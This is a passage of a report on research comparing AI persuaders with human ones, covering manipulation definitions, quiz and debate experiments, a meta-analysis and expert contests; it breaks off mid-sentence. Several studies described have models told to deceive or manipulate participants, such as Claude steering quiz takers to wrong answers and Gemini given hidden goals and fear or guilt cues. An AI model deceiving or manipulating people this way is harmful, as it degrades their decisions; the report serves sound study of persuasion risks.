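# How AI persuaders compare with people, and which skills of influence they already match

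## What persuasion consists of and how it is measured

Persuasion is trying to change what another person believes, wants or does by communicating with them. Salespeople, canvassers, fundraisers and teachers do it for a living, and until recently only people could do it in conversation. A large language model (LLM) is an AI system trained on text that can reply in ordinary language. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, researchers have had LLMs argue about politics, sell products and ask for donations, often comparing them with people given the same task. In *Persuasion with Large Language Models*, a survey that now covers research up to October 2025, Noels, Rogiers and colleagues (2024) conclude that LLMs have frequently persuaded as well as people, or better. How much that means depends on which people the LLMs were compared with and which parts of a persuader's job the task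 required.

### Persuasion and manipulation

Philosophers usually define persuasion more narrowly than the plain definition above. McKenna (2025), in *The Ethics and Epistemology of Persuasion*, draws four conditions from a definition by the communication scholar Daniel O'Keefe. The attempt must succeed, the persuader must intend the effect, the target's attitude must move in the direction the persuader wanted, and the target must change it freely. Experimenters have to drop the condition of success because they need to count failures too. Noels and colleagues therefore count any intentional attempt to shift attitudes, beliefs or behaviour in a specified direction. Intention is awkward to attribute to an LLM, but in practice the experimenters supply it when they instruct the LLM which way to persuade people.

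Persuasion leaves people free to choose, which separates it from coercion and, for some authors, from manipulation. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) contrasts manipulation with rational persuasion, which relies on relevant facts, sound reasons and trustworthy evidence. Manipulation exploits biases and mental shortcuts, or misrepresents information, in ways likely to degrade the target's decision-making. Deception is a form of manipulation that plants false beliefs. Manipulators also tend to hide what they are doing. According to *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), targets of the most dangerous and effective forms of manipulation don't fully understand how or why their judgement is shifting.

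El-Sayed and colleagues treat manipulation as one kind of persuasion. McKenna excludes it, as does Simon (2026) in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*. Simon reserves the word persuasion for giving people reasons that they can inspect and reject. Under either definition, manipulation is hard to separate from other forms of influence. El-Sayed and colleagues mention a fitness coach who cites the proven health benefits of exercise and shames the client's body in the same session. McKenna's examples are harder to classify. A film of a factory farm with almost no narration gives viewers reasons without stating any, while a historian who soberly presents only facts still manipulates readers if those facts are chosen to flatter a favourite. The historian's case is uncomfortably close to the usual experiment, in which the LLM is instructed to argue one side.

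A change of mind also does not show which method produced it. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) gave Google's Gemini 3 Pro a hidden goal and, in one condition, also told it to use manipulative cues such as appeals to fear or guilt. In conversations about public policy, 30.3% of its replies contained such cues when it was told to use them and 8.8% when it was not, but the two versions did not differ significantly in how many people they swayed. Most experiments record whether people changed their minds but not how, so their results concern persuasion in the broad sense, which includes manipulation.

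### Five skills, and one sale that uses them all

This report divides a persuader's work into five skills: reading the target's state of mind, choosing when to ask, argue, concede or close, remembering earlier contact, simulating how alternative messages would land, and keeping going without tiring. This is a working division for sorting evidence, not anyone's theory, and other authors divide the subject differently. Chen, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *The Future of Cognitive Strategy-enhanced Persuasive Dialogue Agents*, name three strategies for a persuasive system: picking a technique, planning a path from topic to topic, and predicting which arguments will carry authority. Noels and colleagues list personalisation, the exploiting of biases, interactivity, consistency and scale, which describe the technology more than the persuader's work. The closest precedent is a list in *Artificial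 Influence* (2023) of ways AI could outdo human persuaders, which includes drafting many replies to pick the best, and freedom from fatigue.

An invented sale illustrates the skills involved in persuasion. Ruth sells cargo bicycles, which are long bicycles with a box for children at the front. Daniel comes into her shop and asks about the price once and the brakes three times. Ruth guesses that money is not the obstacle and asks about his route to school, which ends in a steep hill. He also wrongly believes that the bicycle has old-fashioned rim brakes, so she shows him the disc brakes instead of talking about the warranty.

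Psychologists call the ability to infer other people's beliefs and wishes theory of mind. Ruth did something more demanding, called planning theory of mind, when she found out what Daniel knew and wanted and used it to choose what to tell him. To test this ability, experimenters need targets whose beliefs and wishes are known to them but not to the persuader. They can then score whether the machine asks, whether it guesses right, and whether its next message fits the answer, and test human persuaders on the same targets. These scores have to stay separate because a correct guess doesn't help a salesperson unless it changes the message. Some engineers already build the parts separately. Ma, Guo and colleagues (2026) describe earlier work that splits persuasion among several cooperating agents (LLMs set up to pursue a goal over many steps), with components dedicated to identifying the user's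 emotional state. Personalisation, which means fitting a message to facts about the target, is weaker evidence that a system can infer what the target thinks or wants, because the system may simply receive Daniel's age and postcode on a form and adjust its pitch.

When Daniel says the bicycle looks heavy, Ruth agrees and doesn't press for a sale. She waits until he wonders aloud where he would park it, then proposes a test ride. Chen and colleagues cite the psychologist Robert Cialdini's idea that timing matters as much as content, and they count the well-timed concession as a separate technique, since too much pressure can make the other person walk away. Skill at timing can be tested by keeping the wording of a request fixed and varying when it is made. Some targets get the request at a moment the machine picks, others at a moment an experienced salesperson picks, and others at a random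 turn in the conversation. A machine with the skill should do better than random timing and about as well as the salesperson. If random timing works just as well, timing did not matter in that task, and the test can't show whether the machine or the salesperson has the skill.

Daniel leaves without buying and comes back eleven days later. Ruth remembers the hill and his remark that his younger child hates the rain, and starts from there. The gaps are longer in other trades. *Artificial Influence* gives the example of a doctor who urges a patient to exercise and may not see that patient again for months. A computer can easily keep an exact transcript, but researchers need to test whether the system brings up the right details, avoids the wrong ones, and persuades better as a result. The test requires at least two sessions with the same people. Half of those who return should talk to a system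 that has no record of them, and human persuaders should also meet their own targets twice.

That evening Ruth drafts a text telling her hesitant customer that the discount ends on Friday. She imagines it making a cautious man feel hurried, so she deletes it and offers to bring the bicycle to his hill instead. An LLM can draft such messages on a large scale, which *Artificial Influence* likens to employing a team of speechwriters and choosing the speech most likely to work. But writing twenty messages is easier than knowing which one will succeed. A fair test would have an LLM and an experienced person predict which of several messages will work best on a given audience, then send the messages out at random and compare the results with the predictions. The recipients have to be real people. Noels and colleagues report one case in which simulated users led researchers to expect that personalised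 chatbots would significantly increase green behaviour, but real participants showed no significant change compared with unpersonalised versions.

Tirelessness is the ability to keep up the same effort over many turns, conversations and days. A salesperson shows it if, after thirty customers that day, she answers a customer's question about brakes on his third visit as patiently as she did on his first. Many people could not. Software does not get physically tired, but its replies could still grow repetitive or lose the thread in a long exchange, so its tirelessness also needs testing. The test is to plot persuasive effect against the number of the turn, the conversation and the day, for the machine and for people working ordinary shifts, and see which declines. Throughput, the amount of text a persuader produces in a given time, needs its own measurement because even a very fast typist may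 be worn out by noon.

### The standard experiment

Few studies test those skills one at a time. Most measure the total effect of a conversation, and they do it in much the same way. Suppose researchers want to know whether an LLM can win support for closing a high street to cars. They recruit 300 people and ask each to rate the proposal from 0 (fully against) to 100 (fully in favour). A computer then assigns each person at random to one of three groups: a typed conversation with the LLM, a typed conversation with a human persuader, or a chat with an LLM about cooking. The people who chat about cooking are the control group, whose members get no persuasion. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, even in respects that nobody thought to ask about. After some minutes of conversation everyone rates the proposal again. Invented results might look like this:

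| Group | Average before | Average after | Change | Effect (change minus the control group's change) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM | 42 | 54 | +12 | 10 percentage points |
| Human persuader | 43 | 50 | +7 | 5 percentage points |
| Control | 42 | 44 | +2 | – |

The control group's two points come from whatever moves people without any persuasion, such as thinking about the question a second time, so the researchers subtract them from the other groups' changes. A percentage point (pp) is one unit on the 0 to 100 scale. Percentage points also measure differences between shares of people. If 30 in 100 people sign a petition after the conversation and 20 in 100 do so in the control group, the effect is 10 pp. Some researchers, including Akbulut and colleagues, report such results as odds ratios instead. The odds of signing are 30 to 70 in the first group and 20 to 80 in the control group, which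 gives an odds ratio of about 1.7. This is easy to misread as 1.7 times as many people signing, when the correct figure is 1.5.

The UK government's AI Security Institute and its academic partners tested 19 models on more than 700 political issues with over 76,000 participants. Simon puts the average shift at around 10 points relative to the control group.

How to interpret a measured effect depends on the study's design. Akbulut and colleagues gave their control group cards with one-sided information, so their figures measure how much more the LLM persuaded people than the cards did, and an LLM that only matched the cards would show no effect. Disclosure can also change the result. Noels and colleagues find that people often, though not always, respond less to a message once they learn that an AI wrote it. A change in a rating is only one of the outcomes that studies measure. Some researchers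 only ask people how persuasive a text seems, which does not prove that anyone's opinion changed. Others ask people to give something up, as Akbulut and colleagues did when they let participants spend part of their bonus payment on what they believed was a donation or a trial of a food supplement. Follow-ups weeks later would show whether an effect lasts, but Noels and colleagues found few of them.

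Results measured on different scales cannot be averaged in points, so reviewers often convert each one to Hedges' g. This is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation (the typical spread of individual scores) across both groups, with a slight correction for small samples. A g of zero means no difference. In the high-street example, if individual changes have a standard deviation of 20 points, the 5-point gap between the LLM and the human persuader is a g of about 0.25.

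### What it takes to match a person

An AI system matches people when it performs about as well as a named group of them on a stated task, and the estimate is precise enough to rule out a large gap. Readers of these studies can easily miss the second condition. With 100 people in each group and that same spread of 20 points, the 5-point gap has a 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of true gaps that fit the data) from about half a point in the human's favour to 10.5 points in the LLM's. The interval includes zero, so the difference is "not significant", but that doesn't show the two are equal. The LLM's measured effect was twice the human's, and the experiment was too small to tell whether the two really differ.

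To claim that AI and people are equally persuasive, researchers need to decide in advance how small a gap must be to not matter. They might set that margin at 3 points. With 1,000 people per group and a measured gap of half a point, the confidence interval runs from about −1.3 to 2.3. This is evidence that AI matches people, because the whole interval lies within the margin. Averages over several studies need similar care, since an average gap near zero can combine clear wins and clear losses for AI. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) describes a pooled analysis of seven studies in which AI and people were about equally persuasive on average, but the individual results varied widely.

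The result also depends on which people the AI is compared with. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, distinguishes the median person, the median professional at their own trade, and the best humans alive. The same AI could beat a passer-by, tie with a salesperson and lose to a great diplomat, so sound studies could reach different verdicts. Pay and preparation also affect the result, as does the medium. A canvasser who relies on voice and facial expression can use much less of their skill in a typed chat. The definition of persuasion matters just as much. Linch includes relationship-building, mass persuasion and deception, and on that broad definition places current AI somewhere between the median person and the median professional, even though it has beaten experts in short conversations.

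Those victories do not show which skill produced them. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, found that their systems reliably beat expert persuaders, but that coached experts could tie with an AI limited to human speed and message length. They attribute the AI's advantage to delivering more information quickly. If they had tested the AI only at full speed, an observer could have credited its win to insight into people or a sense of timing. Even the tie does not measure the separate skills, since one side may read people better while the other has more facts. Removing one ingredient at a time is more informative. Noels and colleagues cite an experiment in which an LLM lost more than half of its persuasive effect when it had to argue without facts or evidence. The same method would work for an LLM's memory of earlier conversations or its timing.

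## Contests with ordinary people, and the pooled result of early studies

In most early contests, an LLM competed against whoever was available, usually other members of an online panel who were paid a flat fee. Beating people who have no reason to try doesn't prove much. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) therefore offered human persuaders a bonus for success and targets a bonus for correct answers, so that giving in to bad advice could cost the targets money.

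### A quiz with paid persuaders

In February 2025 the researchers recruited 1,242 people in the United States, of whom 888 took a quiz and 354 acted as persuaders. The quiz had ten questions with two possible answers each. Some were trivia, some paired the right answer with an invented one (did Edvard Munch paint *The Scream* or *The Ballet of the Swan*?), and some asked for a forecast, such as whether New York would be warmer in two weeks. A computer assigned 180 quiz takers to work alone, 354 to chat with a human persuader and 354 to chat with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

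For each question, the persuader saw the correct answer, or the recent trend for forecasts, and a secret instruction to steer the quiz taker towards the right or wrong answer. Each chat lasted two to three minutes. Everyone earned £5, and the fifty most successful human persuaders earned another £10.

| Outcome | Alone | With a human persuader | With Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude minus human (95% interval) |
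|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the persuader's answer, all questions | – | 59.9% | 67.5% | 7.6 pp (4.7 to 10.6) |
| Chose it when the persuader was truthful | – | 85.1% | 88.6% | 3.5 pp (0.8 to 6.1) |
| Chose it when the persuader was deceptive | – | 35.4% | 45.7% | 10.3 pp (5.9 to 14.8) |
| Correct answers under truthful persuasion | 70.2% | 78.0% | 82.4% | 4.4 pp |
| Correct answers under deceptive persuasion | 70.2% | 62.4% | 55.1% | −7.3 pp |

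The first three rows measure what the researchers call compliance. This measure overstates the influence of truthful persuaders, because many quiz takers would have chosen the right answer anyway. The last two rows are easier to interpret because they can be compared with the results of people who worked alone. Truthful persuasion raised accuracy by 12.2 points when it came from Claude and by 7.8 when it came from people. Deception by Claude lowered accuracy by 15.1 points, about twice the drop caused by human deceivers.

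When the researchers left out twelve easy questions, each of which more than 90% of people working alone got right, Claude's lead when telling the truth shrank to 2.7 points and was no longer statistically significant. Its lead when deceiving people stayed at nearly 10 points.

The researchers then tried a second model, DeepSeek v3, from the Chinese company DeepSeek. They recruited 559 more people but no new human persuaders, so they compared DeepSeek with the humans from the first experiment, on the two types of question that both experiments used. DeepSeek misled people more often than the human persuaders had (34.7% against 28.2%). Its overall compliance rate was 62.6% against 59.3%, a difference that was not significant. This does not show that DeepSeek merely matched people, because the reported statistics imply an interval from about zero to nearly 7 points in DeepSeek's favour. The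 researchers also did not randomly assign participants between the two experiments, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

### The lead that shrank

Human persuaders did as well on the tenth question as on the first, but Claude and DeepSeek got worse. Claude began about 13 points ahead of the human persuaders and lost roughly one point per question, which would leave it about 4 points ahead by the end. DeepSeek began 7 points ahead and lost 0.8 points per question, enough to erase its lead.

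This looks more like lost trust than flagging effort. Liu and colleagues found that compliance with Claude fell by about 1.6 points per question when it argued for wrong answers, but did not fall significantly when it argued for right ones. Some quiz takers stayed at least 80% confident in the correct answer while their partner argued for the wrong one. After such an episode, compliance with Claude dropped from 72.6% to 60.5%. The same episode with a human persuader made almost no difference (60.0% before, 59.1% after), which suggests that stubbornness alone does not explain the drop.

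Repetition may also have played a part. Claude and DeepSeek hardly reused more words than people did, but when the researchers had a later Claude model count repeated phrases and arguments, it found between five and six per conversation for the two LLMs and about three for people. The whole quiz took around half an hour, so the result is evidence of how an AI's influence holds up over ten short chats, but only weak evidence of how it would hold up over a working week.

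### Length and conviction

Claude wrote about 70 words per question, DeepSeek about 51 and the human persuaders about 14. The human persuaders had two minutes and the chance of a bonus, but 14 words isn't much of an argument. The LLMs also sounded more certain. People used hedging words such as "maybe" and "probably" roughly 40% more often, while the LLMs used more maximisers, such as "absolutely" and "completely".

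The researchers used mediation analysis to estimate how much each habit contributed to Claude's lead. For each feature, they multiplied how much more Claude used it than people did by how much more quiz takers complied with persuaders who used it more. With all the features in one model, maximisers accounted for about 1.4 points of a lead of nearly 8, with an interval from 0.7 to 2.7. Word count accounted for about 4.8 points, but its interval ran from −1.4 to 10.9, so length might explain much more of the lead than maximisers do, or none of it. Conviction therefore has firmer statistical support as an explanation, though it accounts for less than a fifth of the lead.

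There are other reasons to be cautious about the conviction explanation. DeepSeek used maximisers more often than Claude but persuaded fewer people. The researchers' list of maximisers has only eight words and omits "definitely", which appears repeatedly in the sample chats. Nobody varied the wording at random, either. An experiment that made Claude hedge, or stop at fourteen words, would be better evidence than any count of adverbs. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) did limit an AI to human speed and message length, though against much stronger opponents, and their results favour quantity as the explanation.

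Whatever the right mix, neither habit is one of the persuader's five skills. An earlier contest between OpenAI's GPT-4 and ordinary people shows this more clearly. In UBC Science's *Can AI persuade you to go vegan—or harm yourself?* (2025), a researcher says GPT-4 wrote eight sentences for every two from the human persuaders and gave practical help, such as naming vegan brands. The people were better at asking questions to learn about the person they were talking to. Asking is the first step in reading a target's state of mind, and GPT-4 was persuasive while doing less of it.

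### GPT-4 and the political consultants

*Comparing the persuasiveness of role-playing large language models and human experts* (Hackenburg, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-4 with eight American political consultants, who were professionals, unlike the quiz players. The consultants wrote 18 short messages for or against three propositions: that vaccine mandates are a good response to pandemics, that US elections are rigged, and that deportations are a good solution to illegal immigration. GPT-4 wrote messages of about the same length. In late 2023 the researchers showed the messages to 4,955 Democrats and Republicans and measured their support for the propositions on a 100-point scale.

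Averaged over the three issues, GPT-4's messages beat the consultants' by 3.0 points when arguing for a proposition and by 2.4 when arguing against. But the whole advantage came from right-leaning messages. GPT-4 led by 4.1 points when arguing that elections are rigged, by 3.4 when arguing for deportations (a result that was not significant after correction for multiple tests) and by 6.3 when arguing against vaccine mandates. GPT-4 and the consultants did not differ significantly on the three left-leaning messages.

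All eight consultants were Democrats, and they may have been worse at arguing for things they didn't believe. Their right-leaning messages were as long as their left-leaning ones, but length is a poor measure of effort. The left-leaning messages are therefore the fairer comparison. For those messages, the published figures imply that the gap between GPT-4 and the consultants was within about 3 points either way on elections and deportations, which is reasonable evidence that GPT-4 matched them on those two issues. On vaccine mandates, the interval is wider and GPT-4 could have been 4 or 5 points ahead.

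There were only three human messages for each position, so a result may partly reflect those particular texts. Consultants also tend to work in teams over weeks, and more on slogans and speeches than on paragraphs of under 200 words. The task tested only a small part of their trade, because nobody could reply and the consultants therefore couldn't read people's reactions, choose when to make a point or draw on what someone had said earlier.

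The researchers also told GPT-4 to adopt the language and beliefs of a partisan Democrat or Republican. Across the three issues, these messages were not significantly more persuasive than its ordinary ones, even when the adopted party was the reader's own. Readers could identify the intended party only 46% of the time, so GPT-4 may not have imitated partisans well.

### Seven studies pooled

Results like these prompted Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025) to combine the existing studies in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*. A meta-analysis averages the results of separate studies, giving more weight to the more precise ones. The researchers searched for papers up to May 2025, screened 112 and kept the seven that compared LLMs directly with people and reported enough data to include. Those seven supplied twelve estimates from 17,422 participants. The Claude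 quiz study is among them, but the study with consultants is not.

The average difference was close to zero and precisely estimated, with a Hedges' g of 0.02 in favour of the LLMs and a 95% interval from −0.048 to 0.093. If individual changes have a standard deviation of 20 points, that interval runs from about 1 point in people's favour to 2 points in the LLMs' favour.

The pooled result is a poor guide to any particular contest, though, since clear wins and clear losses can cancel out. Meta-analysts check for this with I², the share of the variation between estimates beyond what sampling chance would produce. Here it was 76%. Together with the width of the interval, that implies, very roughly, that true differences ranged from about −0.2 to a little over +0.2 across settings, or 4 to 5 points in either direction.

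Hölbling and colleagues tested whether the model, the format (a single message or a live conversation) or the topic explained the variation between studies. None had a significant effect on its own. In a single equation with all three, live conversations came out 0.49 higher than single messages, political topics 0.22 lower than health topics, and Claude models 0.24 lower than GPT-4. Together the three factors accounted for 82% of the variation. The table lists what the seven studies covered, and its last column adds up the published coefficients for each combination.

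| Model | Format | Topic | Estimates | Participants | AI's lead from the combined equation (g) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | Single message | Vaccination | 2 | 1,245 | 0.17 |
| GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 | Single message | Policy issues | 2 | 1,608 | −0.05 |
| GPT-3 | Single message | Propaganda | 1 | 4,116 | −0.10 |
| GPT-4 | Single message | Health | 2 | 734 | −0.05 |
| GPT-4 | Conversation | Politics | 2 | 600 | 0.22 |
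| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Conversation | Politics | 2 | 8,411 | −0.02 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Conversation | Quiz | 1 | 708 | −0.07 |

The 82% figure is less impressive than it sounds, because the equation has six coefficients and the studies cover only seven combinations, so a close fit was almost guaranteed. The authors warn of overfitting, which means fitting chance patterns in a small dataset. The studies tested GPT-3 only with single messages and Claude only in conversations, so it is very hard to separate the effect of the model from the effect of the format. The large advantage for conversation depends heavily on 600 people who debated with GPT-4.

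Some of the fitted values are odd. The equation puts Claude slightly behind people on the quiz, where Liu and colleagues found it clearly ahead. It also ranks GPT-3 above GPT-4, a much better model. The only place where the two can be compared directly is single messages about health, and there the GPT-3 researchers asked people how effective a message seemed while the GPT-4 researchers asked about policy support and intentions. (The paper also counts its formats inconsistently, with seven single messages in one place and eight in another, so one row may be slightly off.)

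The human persuaders also varied. They included quiz players hoping for £10, panel members writing about policy, and a public health authority. LLMs equalled them on average, but this does not show that AI matches any one of these groups.

All of the models are now several generations old. OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020 and GPT-4 in March 2023. The version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the quiz dates from October 2024, DeepSeek v3 from that December and Claude 3.7 Sonnet from February 2025. Tadepalli treats the pooled result as an early point in a rising trend, and attributes AI's lead in recent studies to live conversation and better models. The combined equation gives some support to the explanation about conversation but none to the one about better models, since the newest models in the pool, the two Claudes, came out below GPT-4.

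Earlier research found LLMs no more persuasive than ordinary campaign practice. In March 2026, Chen, Kalla and Le reported that seven recent models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI beat standard campaign advertisements in tests on 19,145 people. Claude models were the most persuasive and xAI's Grok the least.

### When people think their partner is an AI

All of these comparisons assume that the target treats both persuaders alike. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments by Tomaino and Jung in which targets treated them differently. Participants discussed a matter of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening, with a partner who took the opposite side. The researchers told some participants that the partner was another participant and others that it was an AI. An LLM wrote the replies in both groups, so only the label differed.

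People who thought they were talking to an AI disagreed openly less often, used fewer negations and fewer words such as "but" and "however", and gave fewer reasons for their own view. They also changed their minds more. Tomaino's explanation is that arguing back strengthens people's existing views by making them produce reasons for them, and that people make the effort with another person because changing someone's mind is satisfying. In pilot studies, participants rated AI as harder to persuade, and many described its position as fixed or hard-coded.

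Three variations fit that explanation. When the researchers told participants that the AI could be persuaded, the participants argued more and the AI's advantage shrank. Giving participants the goal of persuading their partner had the same effect. The advantage disappeared when participants received a single message and could not reply.

So in a live conversation, an AI can have an advantage over a person because of who the target thinks is talking, even if they both write the same things. Hiding the partner's identity removes only part of this problem. Liu and colleagues told quiz takers that their partner might be a person or an AI, and had Claude write casually and make occasional typing mistakes, but 91% of Claude's partners still recognised it as an AI. Of those with a human partner, 51% also thought they were talking to an AI. If that belief makes people easier to persuade, it helped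 Claude more than it helped the human persuaders.

Believing that they faced an AI probably didn't affect the quiz takers much. Among those with human partners, the people who believed this complied no more than the rest. That comparison is small (161 people against 157), and the beliefs weren't assigned at random. Still, a quiz taker who has never heard of Munch has no opinion to defend, and so has less reason to argue with anyone. The consultants' contest is even less open to this concern, because it used one-way messages and readers were about as likely to suspect an AI behind the human messages (25%) as behind GPT-4's (about 22%).

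Live debates on political questions are the most exposed. Salvi, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, ran the debates behind the highest value in the table's last column. They found that GPT-4 out-persuaded people when it had personal data about its opponents. According to PsyPost's *Scientists demonstrate that AI's superhuman persuasiveness is already a reality*, about 75% of GPT-4's opponents correctly identified it as an AI, and people who believed they were debating an AI shifted their opinions more. This pattern fits Tomaino's account, but it would also fit if people who agreed with their opponent decided afterwards that it must have been an AI.

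Being labelled as AI doesn't always make an AI more persuasive. PsyPost's *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies* covers research in which an AI weakened conspiracy beliefs whether or not people recognised it as an AI. The advantage also depends on what people believe about AI, which can change. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had 2,144 Americans talk with ChatGPT about an economic misconception they held. A short warning that ChatGPT was biased against their party cut its persuasive effect by 28%, and people who saw the warning pushed back more.

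Whether to reveal the persuader's identity depends on what the researchers want to know. If they want to predict how a chatbot will affect customers who know it is a chatbot, they should keep the true labels, since any reluctance to argue will also exist in real life. To judge whether the AI is the better persuader, they need targets who believe the same thing about the identity of both persuaders. The cleanest design would present both human and AI persuaders as human to half of their targets and as AI to the other half. The AI's lead under a shared label would then come from what it wrote, and the difference between labels would come from what targets believed about the persuader.

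## Contests with champion debaters, canvassers and fundraisers

Unlike the political consultants who competed with GPT-4, the experts in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* could answer objections. Hackenburg and colleagues posted the paper in June 2026 and revised it that November. Between October 2025 and May 2026, they ran four experiments in which 6,923 people held 18,978 typed conversations. The first three were about opinions on British policy, and the fourth was about giving money to charity.

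In the policy experiments, each participant rated a proposal on three scales from 0 to 100, chatted for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. The ten proposals included keeping the monarchy, returning the Parthenon Marbles and other historic objects, and raising the state pension age. The control group chatted with ChatGPT-4o about something non-political. A computer assigned everyone else an AI or a human persuader who was logged in then. The two sides took turns, for ten turns at most, and the participant could leave after the second.

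The six AI persuaders were Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.6, OpenAI's ChatGPT-4o and GPT-5.4, xAI's Grok 4.20 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers told them all to persuade by giving information, the approach that had worked best in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), the AI Security Institute's study of 19 models.

This format left some of a persuader's skills unused. Everyone talked to a stranger, and nobody discussed the same proposal twice, so persuaders had no earlier meeting to remember. Strict turns also left little room for timing, since persuaders could not interrupt or wait for the other person to go on talking.

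### The people the AI faced

The researchers started with 132 ordinary members of Prolific, an online research panel. They had also held a four-round tournament to look for unusually persuasive members. Over three weeks, 1,154 members tried to persuade 2,634 others in 9,475 conversations, and the most effective advanced after each round. The researchers invited roughly the top tenth to the main experiment, and 87 took part.

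The 56 debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. Four were world champions and 11 were continental champions. The debaters voted on which proposals they expected to argue most persuasively, and the other groups had to argue the same ones. In the third experiment, the human persuaders were 19 canvassers from a British fundraising firm, who had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers.

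| Human group | Persuaders | Hourly pay | Preparation | Effect over control | AI's lead (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | £12 | None | 4.7 pp | 8.2 pp (6.7 to 9.7) |
| Tournament winners | 87 | £24 | 4 days' notice, 3 hours of live practice | 7.2 pp | 5.6 pp (4.1 to 7.1) |
| Elite debaters | 56 | £30 | 21 days' notice, about 8 hours of paid research, 1.5 hours of live practice | 8.3 pp | 4.6 pp (3.1 to 6.1) |
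| Professional canvassers | 19 | £140 | 7 days' notice | 6.9 pp | 5.9 pp (4.3 to 7.5) |

The best tenth of the random laypeople earned an extra £10. In each of the other groups, the top four won prizes of £1,000, £750, £500 and £250. For every conversation, tournament winners and debaters also received a bonus of £15 multiplied by their effectiveness relative to the AI's. The debaters' bonuses averaged £8.50, so on this measure they were a little more than half as effective as the AI.

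Lack of motivation probably doesn't explain these opponents' results, as it might for the quiz players who typed 14 words at a time. The canvassers were at the greatest disadvantage because they had no paid research time and no practice in the chat window, and they did no better than the tournament winners at typed argument about policy. Hackenburg and colleagues accept that people may be more persuasive aloud or in person, but cite evidence that the difference may not be large. In one study, political videos were only slightly more persuasive than text, and in another, skilled non-judgemental listening didn't make video conversations more persuasive. Neither study compared an AI with a canvasser on a doorstep.

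The tournament winners' effect was 2.5 points larger than the random laypeople's. Talent probably explains less than half of that gap. Within the human groups, persuaders' effects had a typical spread of only about 0.7 points. If the tournament's entrants were that similar, picking the best tenth would add little more than a point, and the rest would have to come from better pay and practice.

### Two figures for the same lead

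Hackenburg and colleagues report two figures for the AI's lead over the debaters, 4.6 points and 6.0 points. The lower figure is the difference between the AI's average across all three policy experiments, 12.9 points above the control group, and the debaters' 8.3. The higher figure is based only on the AI's results in the first experiment, about 14 points above control.

The pooled average puts all four human groups on one scale. But only the first experiment randomly assigned people to either a debater or an AI, so 6.0 is the better estimate of the AI's lead over the debaters. The lower pooled average also suggests that the AI did somewhat worse in the third experiment. If so, its 5.9-point lead over the canvassers may be slightly too large.

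No individual's estimated effect exceeded the AI's average of 13.9 points in the first two experiments. The researchers estimated a separate effect for each of the 275 people in those experiments, and a second one for the 43 debaters who came back after coaching. The highest of these 318 estimates was 9.9 points, from a coached debater.

That comparison is imprecise because a debater held only about 18 conversations in the first experiment. If individual changes have a standard deviation of 20 points, one debater's average could be off by 9 points either way. The researchers therefore pulled each estimate towards the average for the person's group, a standard correction that also makes exceptional people harder to spot. Without the correction, three of the 318 people scored significantly above the AI. If everybody had been exactly as good as the AI, chance alone would have produced about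 16. The study therefore gives no sign that any of them could beat these models in a typed argument, though someone elsewhere may be able to.

The AI led on all ten proposals, by 3.0 to 9.6 points. Its lead was larger among people who began by disagreeing, at 8.7 points for those at the 25th percentile of initial agreement and 3.7 for those at the 75th. People who already agree have less room to move. The lead was also larger among those who knew less about the issue (7.0 points against 5.4), as one would expect if the AI's strength lies in supplying information.

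About one in twenty participants left without giving a final rating. In the first two experiments, people with human partners left more often than people with AI partners, which could have distorted the comparison. The AI still led when the researchers recalculated the results under the least favourable assumptions about who had left.

Participants did not learn whether they had met a person or an AI, though many must have guessed. If recognising an AI makes people argue back less, as Tomaino's experiments suggest, it helped the AI here. Knowing that the AI has been told to persuade them may have the opposite effect. According to *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), disclosing persuasive intent makes chatbots less persuasive. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) found no clear loss when they warned people that an AI would try to talk them out of a conspiracy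 theory, but their estimate was imprecise, ranging from 6.1 points less persuasion to 2.5 points more. A campaign that had to disclose its chatbot's purpose might therefore get a smaller advantage than the AI had in these experiments.

### Coaching the debaters

Hackenburg and colleagues let 43 of the debaters study the AI, much as people have improved at some board games by studying the systems that beat them. In two four-hour sessions, the debaters could chat with the AI, read its instructions, and review their old transcripts, each marked with how far the participant's opinion had moved. They could also pick any point in a transcript and see what the AI would have written in their place. Then they argued the same issues again for the same prizes.

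The coaching lengthened their messages by about ten words, or 19%, and led them to make about 1.6 more fact-checkable claims per conversation, an increase of 54%. But it did not make them clearly more persuasive, as their effect rose by only 1.0 point, with an interval from −0.5 to 2.5.

The AI's lead over the coached debaters was 4.1 points (2.5 to 5.7). The drop from the earlier 6.0 overstates the effect of coaching, because the AI also seems to have done slightly worse in the second experiment than in the first. The coaching lasted only eight hours, and a debater who trained this way for a year might improve more. Still, these debaters already averaged nearly nine years of competition, and by this point they had done about 16 hours of paid preparation and about 25 practice conversations.

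### Slowing the AI down

The researchers' other approach was to handicap the AI. In the first experiment, a debater took about 95 seconds to write a reply of 54 words. The AI's replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second. If a turn was one message from each side, the AI wrote about 2,000 words in a typical seven-turn conversation, while a debater wrote fewer than 400.

In the second experiment, some participants met an AI whose replies averaged about 55 words and took 92 seconds to appear. Imposing the delay was easy. The length was harder to control, because models that had instructions to write about 51 words tended to write more or fewer. The researchers solved this by changing the instruction every day, according to a formula:

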